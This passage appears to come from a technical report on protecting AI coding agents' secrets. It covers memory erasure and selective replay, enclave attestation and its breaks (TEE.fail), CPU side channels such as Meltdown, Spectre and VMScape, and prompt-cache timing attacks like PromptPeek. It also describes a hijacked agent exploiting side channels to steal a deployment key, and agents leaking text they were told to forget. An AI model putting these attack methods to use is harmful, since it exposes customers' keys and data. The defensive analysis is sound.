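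The version with four messages also answered questions better, scoring 31.8 before deletion against 27.8 for the session summaries. The score measures how closely an answer's words match the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. After 1% of the messages were deleted, the four-message version scored 30.7 and the session summaries scored 13.8. When the model rewrote the lost summaries from the surviving messages, their score returned to 27.9, but the rewriting took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. An agent that has to honour deletion requests should therefore write its notes from short passages. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages by default, and in the six-message test only one of its 11 memories survived deletion under LinEra.

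Erasure takes about 9 milliseconds in a store of a million items when memories depend only on original messages. The proof doesn't cover text in RAM at the moment of deletion, side channels, the model's weights or copies made earlier. LinEra also leaves the links between items visible, so an attacker can see how many descendants a deleted message had. If a tool reads the memory store without going through LinEra, the record of parents will be incomplete.

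### Forgetting in a running session

LinEra erases stored memories, but an agent in the middle of a task may already have the text in its context. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to behave, after forgetting, as it would have if it had never seen the text.

Their method, selective replay, works as follows:

1. While the agent runs, the controlling program records which inputs went into each reply, plan, tool call and summary.
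2. On a deletion request, it looks up the step at which the text first entered the session.
3. It cuts the KV cache back to the point just before that step. Everything before it is clean, because the agent hadn't yet seen the text.
4. It runs the later steps again with the text removed. Tools that only read data can run again or return their recorded results. Tools with outside effects run in simulation, so the agent doesn't send the same email twice.

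If a session has T steps and the text entered at step τ, the method replays T − τ + 1 steps. If the text entered at step 181 of 200, the method replays 20 steps, while a full restart takes 200.

Cutting text out of the cache leaves information about it in the cached values for later words, because the model computed those values from the earlier words. When Yao and colleagues removed only the text's own part of the cache, the agent still leaked the text in up to 93% of sessions, depending on the test suite.

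They compared the method with simpler ones in 280 sessions from three test suites, using an eight-billion-parameter model. The leak rates below are the lowest and highest across the three suites.

| Method | Sessions that leaked the text | Average tokens processed again |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 55 |
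| Remove the original text but keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 200 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 133 |
| Restart without the text | 0% | 1,235 |
| Restart, reusing the cache for the unchanged beginning | 0% | 202 |

In one test suite, the agent didn't leak the text after being told to forget it, but only because the test question didn't ask for it. When the researchers asked the agent six different questions, including one that asked what it had been told to forget, it revealed the text in every session they tested.

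Searching an agent's output for the deleted words can also miss their influence. In another test, a user ruled out one of two similar companies and later withdrew that preference. Agents that had never seen the preference avoided that company in 32% of cases. After the researchers deleted the memory record or told the agent to forget, it avoided the company every time, without mentioning why. With selective replay, the rate was 32% again. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that an agent's failure to use information doesn't show that its learned state is clean.

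Selective replay saves much less compared with a restart that reuses the cache, which is the fairer comparison. The remaining saving comes from knowing which later steps didn't depend on the deleted text. In the main test, half of the later steps were independent of it by design, and the researchers told the system which ones. If every later step depends on the text, selective replay saves nothing over this restart. Replay also can't undo an email the agent has already sent, and it reuses the user's later messages even if the user would have written something else.

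If a developer pastes the deployment key into the chat, the customer should replace the key at the deployment service before trying to delete the copies. Replacing it makes every leaked copy useless, including those in logs that nobody knows about. Deletion matters more for information that nobody can replace, such as source code or a medical history.

### Enclaves

All of these methods require trusting whoever runs the computer. A cloud operator could copy the agent's memory before the program destroys the key. An enclave is meant to prevent this by protecting an area of memory, or a whole virtual machine, from the host's software. The processor blocks access from outside the enclave, and many designs also encrypt the enclave's data when it moves from the processor to the memory chips. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA are current examples that cover whole virtual machines, and Intel's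 older SGX covers parts of a program.

The customer also needs evidence that a real enclave is running the right program before sending it a secret. Remote attestation provides this. If the customer puts the broker in an enclave on the rented machine, it can receive the deployment key like this:

1. As the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
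3. The machine produces a report containing the hash, the firmware version and the enclave's public key. It signs the report with an attestation key, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate.
4. The customer's own server checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the deployment key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

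If the host loads a modified program, the hash changes and the customer's server doesn't release the key. Attestation doesn't show that the program is safe, though. An agent in an enclave can still upload the customer's files if its instructions and network rules allow it.

### Agents that can prove they will forget

An enclave could also let an agent convince others that it will forget what they tell it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses game theory to study what this would make possible.

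One use is selling information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, and Schlegel and Sun propose credible forgetting as a solution. Suppose a researcher wants to sell the coding agent's customer a report about a security flaw. The customer's purchasing agent could run inside an enclave. The researcher checks the enclave's attestation and then sends the report. The agent reads it and returns only "buy" or "don't buy". If it decides against buying, the enclave destroys the report and everything the agent derived from it.

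Forgetting can also benefit the one who forgets. Schlegel and Sun describe a seller who meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount on both days, and the seller doesn't know that amount. It is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

A seller with a memory charges 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, the seller raises the price to 0.6 on the second day, and otherwise keeps it at 0.3. The customer expects this, so anyone who values the product at less than 0.6 refuses to buy on the first day. With probability 0.4, the customer's value is above 0.6 and the seller earns 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. With probability 0.3, it is between 0.3 and 0.6 and the seller earns 0.3. The seller therefore earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. A seller who provably forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 on both days, so the customer has no reason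 to hide what they're willing to pay. Half of all customers buy both times, so this seller earns more, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average.

These results assume that forgetting is complete. In the model, a player who forgets can't distinguish between situations that differ only in the forgotten information, and can't recover the information later. For a real agent, this means that only the permitted answer may leave the enclave. The agent's timing, memory access pattern and wording must reveal nothing else about the information. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have extracted data from enclaves through side channels, but they assume in their model that enclaves work.

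Even a small leak could spoil the sale. If the purchasing agent takes slightly longer to respond whenever the flaw is in the login code, the customer learns where to look and may find the flaw without paying. A measured bound on the leak would be more useful than a general claim that the enclave is secure, because the buyer and seller could compare the bound with the value of the information.

### Why encrypted memory can still reveal values

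In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both to the deterministic memory encryption in current enclaves, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted data until the key changes.

An observer can therefore see when a value repeats. Suppose a program in an enclave writes the bits of a secret one after another to the same address, and nothing else in that block of memory changes. If the observer records the encrypted blocks X, Y, Y, X, the bits must be 0110 or 1001, and knowing any one bit reveals the others. When only a few values are possible, the observer can build a dictionary that links encrypted blocks to their contents without breaking the encryption.

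TEE.fail uses such observations to extract secrets, including the keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can produce a valid report for a program that isn't running in an enclave. The customer's server would then release the deployment key to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek, stolen attestation keys can also compromise Nvidia's protection for programs on graphics processors. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses refer to the same location in the memory chips, which lets the attacker reach protected data.

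The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But the attack also worked against AMD machines with an added protection called Ciphertext Hiding, which doesn't stop a device from reading the data that passes between processor and memory.

Encrypting the same data differently on each write would prevent this kind of observation. An older version of SGX for consumer computers did this, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance. Sakurai says fixing current enclaves requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware, and doesn't expect them soon.

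### What the vendors exclude

The manufacturers don't treat these attacks as flaws they need to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, while confirming that the research extends to Intel's newer server processors.

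This limit is reasonable for a customer who fears a co-tenant or an intruder in the cloud provider's software, since neither can open the machine. It's a much bigger problem for credible forgetting. In the sale of the security report, the buyer may own the computer that is supposed to forget, which would give the person with the strongest motive to break the enclave physical access to it. The researcher should insist on a machine run by someone other than the buyer.

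Some recent attacks don't need physical access, so the manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. It also discusses FABRICKED, an attack that gets around SEV-SNP's protections by changing how the processor routes data during startup.

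Sakurai proposes a partial remedy for physical attacks, in which the verifier also checks who manages the machine. The cloud provider or another organization issues a certificate for the unique identification number of each of its processors. Before releasing a key, the customer's server compares the number in that certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. An attacker who breaks an enclave at home can't pass it off as one in the provider's data centre, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen attestation key to the attacker's own chip.

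The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. It relies on the organization keeping attackers away from its machines, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee with access to them. The customer again has to trust the operator's staff, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. A broker on hardware that the customer controls avoids this problem for the deployment key. An enclave is more useful for the source files, which the agent has to process on the rented machine.

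## How shared processors leak data across memory boundaries

The credential broker has to compute with the deployment key to sign a release, and on the rented machine it shares a processor with a co-tenant. If the broker's effects on the caches depend on the key, the co-tenant can learn about the key by timing its own work.

### From a secret to a timing difference

Suppose the broker's signing code reads a table from memory only for key bits that are 1. Loading the table pushes some of the co-tenant's data out of the shared cache, so the co-tenant's next read of that data has to go to main memory, which takes longer. A slow read suggests the bit is 1, and a fast read suggests it is 0.

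One program can also speed up another's reads. When two programs use the same physical copy of a library, any part that one has just used is already in the cache, so the other can read it faster.

| Where the data is | Processor cycles | Time at 3 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| First-level cache | 3 | 1 ns |
| Second-level cache | 12 | 4 ns |
| Last-level cache, which several cores share | 40–70 | 13–23 ns |
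| Main memory | 200–300 | 67–100 ns |

The figures for the first two levels come from an example in Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues' *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), and the others are typical of recent desktop and server processors. A program on the same machine can detect such differences with the processor's cycle counter. These differences are much smaller than the usual variation in network delays, but *Triosecuris* (2026), a paper on defences, notes that an observer can sometimes detect cache effects remotely.

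### How many measurements it takes

A single timing measurement is rarely enough to tell whether a bit is 0 or 1, because interrupts, other programs and changes in the processor's speed also affect the timing. The attacker therefore repeats the measurement and averages the results.

Let d be the difference between the average times in the two cases, and let s be the standard deviation of a single measurement, which describes how noisy it is. The average of n independent measurements has a smaller standard deviation, s/√n. The attacker sets a threshold halfway between the two average times and guesses wrong if noise pushes the measured average past it, a distance of d/2. The probability of this is

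error = Φ(−d√n / 2s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x.

Suppose d is 1 microsecond, which is roughly a dozen extra reads from main memory, and s is 20 microseconds. With 6,400 measurements per bit, √n is 80, so the error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. An attacker who can take 10,000 measurements per second needs 0.64 seconds for each bit and a little under three minutes for the 256-bit key, and will get about six bits wrong. With 14,400 measurements per bit, the error falls to 0.13%. The attack then takes about six minutes and recovers around 70% of keys without any wrong bits.

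For an error of 2.3%, the formula gives

n = 16(s/d)².

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of measurements needed, for example from 6,400 to 25,600. If the noise is as large as the signal, 16 measurements are enough. Attacks from the same processor are often fast because their measurements have little noise.

Averaging doesn't remove slow drift, such as the processor slowing down as it heats up, because the drift affects many measurements in the same way. Averaging also requires the secret to stay the same while the attacker repeats the measurement. If the broker uses a random value once and discards it, the attacker has only one chance to measure it.

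### Cache attacks on AES

In *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* (2005), Osvik, Shamir and Tromer applied this principle to AES, the most widely used method of encrypting stored data. They showed that a program without special privileges could attack another program on the same processor despite memory protection, sandboxing and virtualization.

Fast AES software at the time used precomputed tables. In the first round of encryption, it combined each byte of the data with a byte of the key using exclusive-or, and used the result to choose which table entry to read. A cache stores memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, and each block held 16 table entries. An attacker who saw which block the software used therefore learned four of the result's eight bits. If the attacker also knew the data byte, this gave four bits of the key byte. The attacker can recover the missing bits from later rounds,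 which combine more of the key.

Osvik and colleagues attacked an encrypted disk partition on Linux and reported recovering the full key after 800 writes to the partition, which took 65 milliseconds. For some of their methods, the attacker only needed to trigger encryption with the unknown key, and one type of attack didn't require knowing the specific data before or after encryption.

The fix is to make the software's memory accesses independent of the key. Most desktop and server processors now have instructions that run AES without tables in memory. Other code that handles keys, including the broker's signing code, also needs memory accesses that don't depend on the key.

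### Finding the victim's machine

The attacker's program also has to run on the same machine as the victim. In a public cloud, the provider decides which customers share a machine, which might seem to protect any particular target.

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues tested whether an attacker could share a physical machine with a chosen target on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. They worked out how network addresses related to the type and location of machines, then started new virtual machines where a target was likely to be. Spending a few dollars gave them a 40% chance of landing on the target's physical machine. They could then use the shared cache to estimate how busy a neighbouring virtual machine was, though this reveals much less than a cryptographic key would.

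A provider can make its network harder to map, but Ristenpart and colleagues preferred to let customers pay for machines they don't share. Researchers still study how attackers get their programs onto the same machine as a victim's. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) is a guide to these attacks in serverless clouds, where customers upload short programs and the provider chooses where each one runs.

### Meltdown

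Cache attacks on AES revealed which part of a table the victim was using. In 2018, researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that reveal the contents of memory directly, including data that no program is using at the time.

Both exploit the way processors work ahead. Reading from main memory takes hundreds of cycles, so the processor carries out later instructions while it waits. If those instructions shouldn't have run, it discards their results and restores its earlier state, but it doesn't restore the cache. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that people had assumed restoring the earlier state kept such errors from having consequences for security.

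In the Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a kernel address. The page table marks the address as off limits to the program, so the processor raises a fault instead of returning the value. On vulnerable processors, however, the instructions that follow can briefly use the value before the fault takes effect. If one of them reads from a memory location that depends on the secret byte, the data at that location stays in the cache after the processor discards the instructions' results. The program then times memory reads to find which location was cached, and works out the byte from that.

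At the time, this exposed almost everything in the machine's memory, because every process's page table also mapped the kernel's memory. On Linux and macOS, the kernel's mappings covered all physical memory, including the pages of every other process.

In *Meltdown* (2018), Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with 0.02% of bytes wrong, using an Intel feature that suppresses the error signal from the forbidden read. Without the feature, the rate was 123 kilobytes per second. The attack worked on seven Intel processors in the laboratory and in virtual machines on two cloud services, where the researchers read only their own data.

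An attacker in a container could read the memory of other containers on the same host, because they all shared one kernel. System call filters didn't help, since the attack needs only ordinary memory reads. Customers with fully separate virtual machines were better protected, because a guest's page tables map only the guest's own kernel. This is another advantage of microVMs over containers, though later attacks crossed the virtual machine boundary too.

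Lipp and colleagues couldn't make Meltdown work on AMD or Arm processors. However, they saw discarded instructions leave traces in the cache on both, so they left open whether a faster version of the attack might succeed.

### Why separate kernel page tables stop Meltdown

Kernel page-table isolation defends against Meltdown by giving the kernel a separate page table. A process's own table includes only a few small pieces of the kernel, which the processor needs to switch modes. When the process makes a system call, the processor enters the kernel through one of these pieces, and the kernel loads its own full table. The kernel switches back to the process's table before the process continues.

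Meltdown depends on the processor translating a forbidden address and fetching the data before it enforces the permission. With the entry gone, the processor can't translate the address into a physical location to fetch from. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that the change stopped the leak except for those few remaining pieces. The method already existed as KAISER, which was designed to hide the kernel's location in memory and happened to block Meltdown.

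This defense adds a page-table switch in each direction to every system call, and *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) also lists extra work when the kernel copies a program's data. Programs that make many system calls, such as the coding agent's build tools, therefore slow down the most.

The defence assumes that an attacker can't reach memory outside the current address space. *Fallout* (2019) describes how an earlier attack, Foreshadow, disproved this on some Intel processors by reading pages that the page table didn't map. The paper's own attack, also called Fallout, reads data the kernel has recently written. Intel has since built protection against Meltdown into its processors, but these two attacks show that removing a page table entry doesn't fully protect memory when a processor runs instructions before it finishes checking them.

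### Why they don't stop Spectre

In a Spectre attack, the attacker makes the processor mispredict what the victim's code will do next, which causes the victim's own code to read a secret it is allowed to access.

Suppose the deployment key is in the same process as a tool that returns an item from a list. Before each read, the tool checks that the requested position is within the list. The check normally passes, so the processor comes to predict that it will. If a request then arrives with a position far past the end, the processor may continue as though the check had passed and read whatever is there, which could be the key. The processor discards the result when it detects the wrong prediction, but by then the value may have affected the cache.

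Separate kernel page tables make no difference here, because a process needs its own memory and the entries for that memory have to stay in its page table. The kernel is vulnerable too. It uses its full page table when it handles a system call, so if the processor guesses wrong while running kernel code, it can expose any memory mapped in that table.

The example exploits a wrong prediction about whether a check will pass, an attack researchers call variant 1. In variant 2, the processor wrongly predicts the destination of a jump. Programs on the same core may share the records used for these predictions, so an attacker in one process or virtual machine can influence the predictions in another.

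Spectre affects many more processors than Meltdown, including those from AMD and Arm, but it takes more preparation because the attacker has to find suitable code in the victim's program. No single fix stops it. Developers change vulnerable code so that a wrong guess by the processor can't reach a secret, and operating systems clear or separate the processor's prediction records when they switch between programs.

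### Can software protect secrets in one address space?

Before Spectre, a timing attack could only observe work that a program actually did, so developers could concentrate on hardening the code that handled keys. Spectre can also expose data that is just stored in memory, so developers have to consider all the code in the same address space.

V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, once kept different websites' code apart within a single process by checking each program's memory accesses. Mcilroy and colleagues, who work on V8 at Google, concluded that no known set of software measures could protect secrets in this arrangement on current processors.

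Processors save time by remembering recent work, so their speed depends on hidden information. An attacker can detect the differences in speed even with an imprecise clock. The first two cache levels differ by 9 cycles, or 3 nanoseconds, while a typical program's clock advances in steps of 1,000 nanoseconds. But if the attacker repeats the fast or slow operation 400 times before checking the clock, the difference grows to 1,200 nanoseconds, which is more than one step. The researchers prove in a mathematical model that this works for any clock with a steady average rate. A clock that counted all the time the processor had saved as time used by the program would be safe, but it would defeat the purpose of saving time.

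In languages such as JavaScript, software checks keep one program from reading another's data, for example by testing whether an item is within a list or has the expected type. The processor can mispredict the result of any of these checks. Mcilroy and colleagues combined such mispredictions with timing to build what they call a universal read gadget, a procedure that can read any bit in the process's memory even though the language forbids it. They leaked over 1 kilobyte per second with 99.99% accuracy in C++, and over 10 bytes per second in JavaScript even with a low-resolution clock.

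They then tried to repair V8 and measured the slowdown on a JavaScript benchmark called Octane.

| Protection | Slowdown on Octane |
|---|---|
| Stop the processor from working ahead at every branch | 2.8 times |
| Replace jumps whose destination the processor would guess | 1.52 times |
| Force list positions into range, even after a wrong guess | 10% |
| Neutralize reads that follow any wrongly guessed check | 19% |

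The protections with lower overhead covered only some attacks. None of the four stopped variant 4, in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier instruction has overwritten the old value. The protections were also easy to remove by accident. One engineer added an optimization to V8 that removed some of them as unnecessary work.

Chrome therefore moved different sites into separate processes. The same problem affects the in-process isolation methods for agents. Even if a WebAssembly compiler inserts every check correctly, the processor can still speculatively execute past one, so developers should assume that a tool running inside the controlling program can read everything in that process.

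The proof covers the clock, but the claim about software is weaker. It rests on the failure of everything the researchers tried and on their judgement that repairing the rest of V8 and the browser would take too much work, so it doesn't rule out better methods. They did prove one protection against variant 1 correct in their own model, and *Triosecuris* presents a formally verified defence against attacks that misdirect a program's jumps. But each such proof covers one class of wrong guess, and researchers keep finding new classes.

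### A test of the argument at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs customers' programs on servers around the world. Unlike Chrome, its Workers service puts thousands of these programs in a single process because starting a process for each would be slow. To prevent Spectre attacks, Cloudflare froze each program's clock while the program was computing and banned multiple threads, which can serve as a substitute clock. It also monitored programs for suspicious activity and moved any it flagged into their own processes.

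An earlier attack leaked only 120 bits per hour, and Cloudflare's monitoring relied on attacks being about that slow. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaked up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16% accuracy. The attack got the time from another computer over an open network connection and repeated the cache effect until the timing difference was large enough to measure. Even a clock over 1,200 kilometres away was precise to within hundreds of microseconds.

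The attack ran on Cloudflare's live service and stole a login token from a program the researchers had set up themselves. Handling the network connection changed the activity pattern that the monitoring system looked for, so the system didn't isolate the attacker's program. A program could also run for more than 20 hours, which removed another limit the defence had counted on.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack. It has since improved its monitoring, limited which addresses a wrongly guessed read can use, and given each customer's memory its own memory protection key. The case supports Mcilroy and colleagues' view of clocks. The protection keys rely on the processor, as they would have expected. The matter isn't settled, because Cloudflare still runs many customers in one process, but an agent developer with fewer programs to run has little reason to take that risk.

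### VMScape

Processor makers have added features to keep a virtual machine, or guest, from influencing the host's branch predictions. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in this protection. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, had made their attack public in September 2025.

Earlier fixes protected the host's kernel from a guest but not the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process such as QEMU. A malicious guest could train the processor's predictor and then cause QEMU to run, triggering mispredictions that revealed QEMU's memory.

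The earlier Spectre fixes did not prevent this because Linux applied its protection for ordinary processes when it switched between them. QEMU can start running after a guest pauses without such a switch, according to kernel documentation quoted in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025). The guest's training was still in the predictor then.

Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* reports that the attack leaked 32 bytes per second from unmodified QEMU on AMD's Zen 4 processors. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that extracting a disk-encryption key took about 18 minutes. At 32 bytes per second, a 32-byte key leaks in one second, so most of the time was presumably spent finding the key.

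All of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5 are vulnerable, as are several generations of Intel's. The attacker must control a virtual machine on the host, which a co-tenant can do by renting one. QEMU may not hold the customer's key, but according to the kernel's documentation, a program inside a guest may also be able to use the hypervisor to attack the guest's own kernel. A program injected into the agent's microVM might then reach data elsewhere in that microVM.

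Linux now clears the predictor after a potentially malicious guest has run and before a process like QEMU continues. The slowdown is small for most workloads, but it grows if the guest often relies on QEMU. Hosts that run two threads on one core may need a further setting to separate the threads' predictions. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says the company's existing protections can also address the problem.

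Xen, another hypervisor, isn't affected. Solar Designer quotes Xen developer Olivier Lambert, who explains that Xen passes device requests through queues, so the software that imitates a device is much less likely to run next on the same processor core. Nobody chose this design to prevent the attack, but it removed the conditions for it.

### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026, researchers from the VUSec group disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a form of Spectre variant 2 that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets just-in-time compilers, which translate programs into machine code while they run (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). Browsers, language runtimes and the operating system's kernel contain such compilers. An agent's code runner often uses one too, since it may execute JavaScript the model has just written.

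The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports three further side-channel flaws in AMD's Turin server processors that could expose one process's data to another inside a virtual machine. Google's customers have to install operating-system patches and also stop and restart their virtual machines. An agent that keeps one virtual machine open for weeks therefore stays exposed until someone restarts the machine, even if Google has finished its part.

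StackWarp and SKYFALL, two other recent attacks on AMD processors, require privileged control of the host, which an ordinary co-tenant lacks, so they mainly threaten enclaves.

### What the leak rates mean for the coding agent

The reported rates differ by a factor of more than 300,000. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to leak the 256-bit deployment key and the 100 megabytes of source files.

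| Attack | Best reported rate | Key | Source files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown (Lipp and colleagues) | 503 kB/s | 64 microseconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Spectre in C++ (Mcilroy and colleagues) | 1 kB/s | 32 milliseconds | 28 hours |
| VMScape (Graf and colleagues) | 32 bytes/s | 1 second | 36 days |
| Spectre at Cloudflare (Schwarzl and colleagues) | 12 bits/s | 21 seconds | 2.1 years |

These times don't include finding the data or correcting errors, so real attacks take longer. Even the slowest attack is fast enough to steal the key. The source files are much safer, since the only attack that could copy them within an hour is Meltdown, which has had a fix since 2018. A co-tenant might still pick out a short valuable passage, such as a password in a configuration file.

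### What an attacker needs

An attacker must first share hardware with the victim. Attacks on the predictor or the smallest caches usually require running on the same processor core, but a program on another core can still observe the last-level cache. The co-tenant can reach the victim's hardware through luck or repeated rentals. A hijacked coding agent already shares a machine with its broker, unless the customer has moved the broker elsewhere.

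The attacker also needs a timer. A sandbox can withhold precise clocks from generated code, but an agent that can contact other computers can get the time from them, as the Cloudflare attack did. Withholding the clock only helps if it makes the attack take longer than the secret remains useful.

Most of these attacks require running code on the machine. A co-tenant pays to do this, and a coding agent does it by design, because it executes programs that the model writes. Sandbox rules rarely block these attacks, because the attacking program only reads its own memory and measures time, as ordinary programs do. A few attacks only require sending requests to the victim and timing the replies.

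Finally, a cache attack like the one on AES requires the victim to use the key repeatedly. If the broker signs five releases a day and the attacker needs 6,400 measurements, collecting them takes three and a half years. Requiring a person to approve each release therefore also limits how often an attacker can observe the key in use. If the broker signed any request it received, an attacker could collect the same number of measurements in minutes. This limit doesn't help against Spectre, which only requires the key to be in memory that the broker's code can read. A broker that loads the key at startup keeps it there all day.

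## Leaks from shared model servers and encrypted traffic

Most attacks on shared processors require running a program on the victim's machine. A model server is easier to reach, since it accepts requests from anyone with an account. The coding agent's sandbox doesn't prevent leaks from the server, because the agent has to send its instructions, source files and tool results there, and the server's response times can depend on that text. Someone without an account can also learn about the agent's work by watching the encrypted connection.

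### A request's path through the server

A model server handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the coding agent sends a prompt, the following happens:

1. The server splits the prompt into tokens and puts the request in a queue.
2. A scheduler combines requests from several customers into a batch, so that the GPU can work on them together.
3. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. It stores its intermediate results for each token in the KV cache.
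4. In the decoding phase, the model uses the KV cache to produce the rest of the reply one token at a time.
5. The server usually streams each token to the customer as soon as it is ready.

The stored results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can therefore reuse the results for that part, a technique called prompt caching.

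The server software vLLM divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a hash for each block,

h(j) = H(h(j − 1), tokens in block j).

Each hash includes the previous one, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that these hashes depend on the text alone. Unless the operator adds a customer identifier to the hash, one customer's prompt can match another's.

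| Source of the leak | Who can observe it | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt caching | Another customer of the same server | Whether someone recently sent a particular text, and sometimes unknown text |
| Batching | Another customer of the same server | How busy the server is, and whether a request in the queue reused cached text |
| Speculative decoding | Anyone who can see when the tokens arrive | How predictable the reply is |
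| Packet sizes and timing | Anyone on the network path | The topic, the kind of task or the agent in use, and sometimes the wording |

A shared GPU can also expose text directly if it doesn't clear its memory, as LeftoverLocals showed.

### What a fast reply reveals

When the beginning of a prompt is in the cache, the server skips that part of the prefill phase and returns the first token sooner. An attacker can send a prompt, ask for a one-token reply and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

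The coding agent might read a public notice about a security flaw in a software library. If its prompt is a standard template followed by the notice, a co-tenant can send the same text and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that some customer is dealing with the flaw and may still be vulnerable, though it doesn't identify the customer unless the text does.

The attacker can also try to recover unknown text by guessing what comes next. Suppose the agent reads a configuration file containing a 256-bit password that takes up 32 tokens, each with 256 possible values. If the server matches single tokens, the attacker can guess one token at a time and needs at most 8,192 guesses, as in the byte-by-byte attack on the deployment key. If the server matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens, the attacker must guess at least one block of entirely unknown tokens, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values. In both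 cases, the attacker must also know everything in the prompt before the password.

An attacker cannot easily average out noise by repeating the measurement, because the first attempt puts the guessed text in the cache. A second attempt may then be fast even if nobody else ever sent that text.

### The Stanford audit

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether commercial services shared caches between customers. The researchers examined 17 providers in September and October 2024, using their own accounts for both victim and attacker.

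The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each counted as one token. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. For comparison, the researchers timed entirely new random prompts. They collected 250 measurements of each kind.

Gu and colleagues compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the point where two distributions differ most. For example, if 80% of the repeated prompts but only 20% of the new ones return a token within half a second, the difference at that point is 60 percentage points. The test then gives the probability of a difference at least that large if caching had no effect. They tested only whether the repeated prompts were faster, and they required a probability below one in 100 million.

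They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache between all customers for at least one model. At OpenAI, that was a text embedding model. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organization, as did OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, which matched the companies' documentation.

The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or updating their documentation.

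The audit shows that real services had this leak despite network delays and other customers' traffic. But it used long prompts, and detection was no better than chance for very short ones. Gu and colleagues also couldn't recover unknown prompts in practice, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial services now generally limit their caches to an organization, workspace or account. These limits don't always separate users, because a reseller may send many customers' requests through one account. Sun and Xiao have observed resellers that merge their clients' identities. If the coding agent's customer buys access through such a reseller, the provider may treat a stranger's requests as the customer's own.

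### Recovering whole prompts

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more success at recovering prompts with an attack called PromptPeek. The attack uses the order in which the server answers requests, which is easier to detect than a small timing difference.

At the time, the server software SGLang gave priority to requests that shared more text with its cache. PromptPeek uses a language model to suggest likely next tokens and sends a request for each suggestion, together with dummy requests. If one suggestion matches the victim's prompt, the server answers that request earlier. The attacker adds the matching token to the known text and repeats.

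On the researchers' own server, PromptPeek recovered all or part of 95% of prompts with no prior knowledge. Ordinary instructions were the easiest, with 899 of 1,000 recovered completely. It completely recovered only 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, because these contained emojis, typos and unusual structures. The attack needed far fewer requests when the attacker knew the prompt's template. In one case, it took 60 requests to find the gender, age, weight and height that a user had entered in a fitness template.

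The test server had one GPU and little traffic. With more than 200 simulated users, each sending about one request every four minutes, the attack recovered much shorter pieces of text because new requests pushed the victim's text out of the cache. The researchers didn't test a public cloud, where the attacker's request might go to a different GPU. Newer versions of SGLang also answer requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal PromptPeek relied on.

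### Whether a busy server hides the leak

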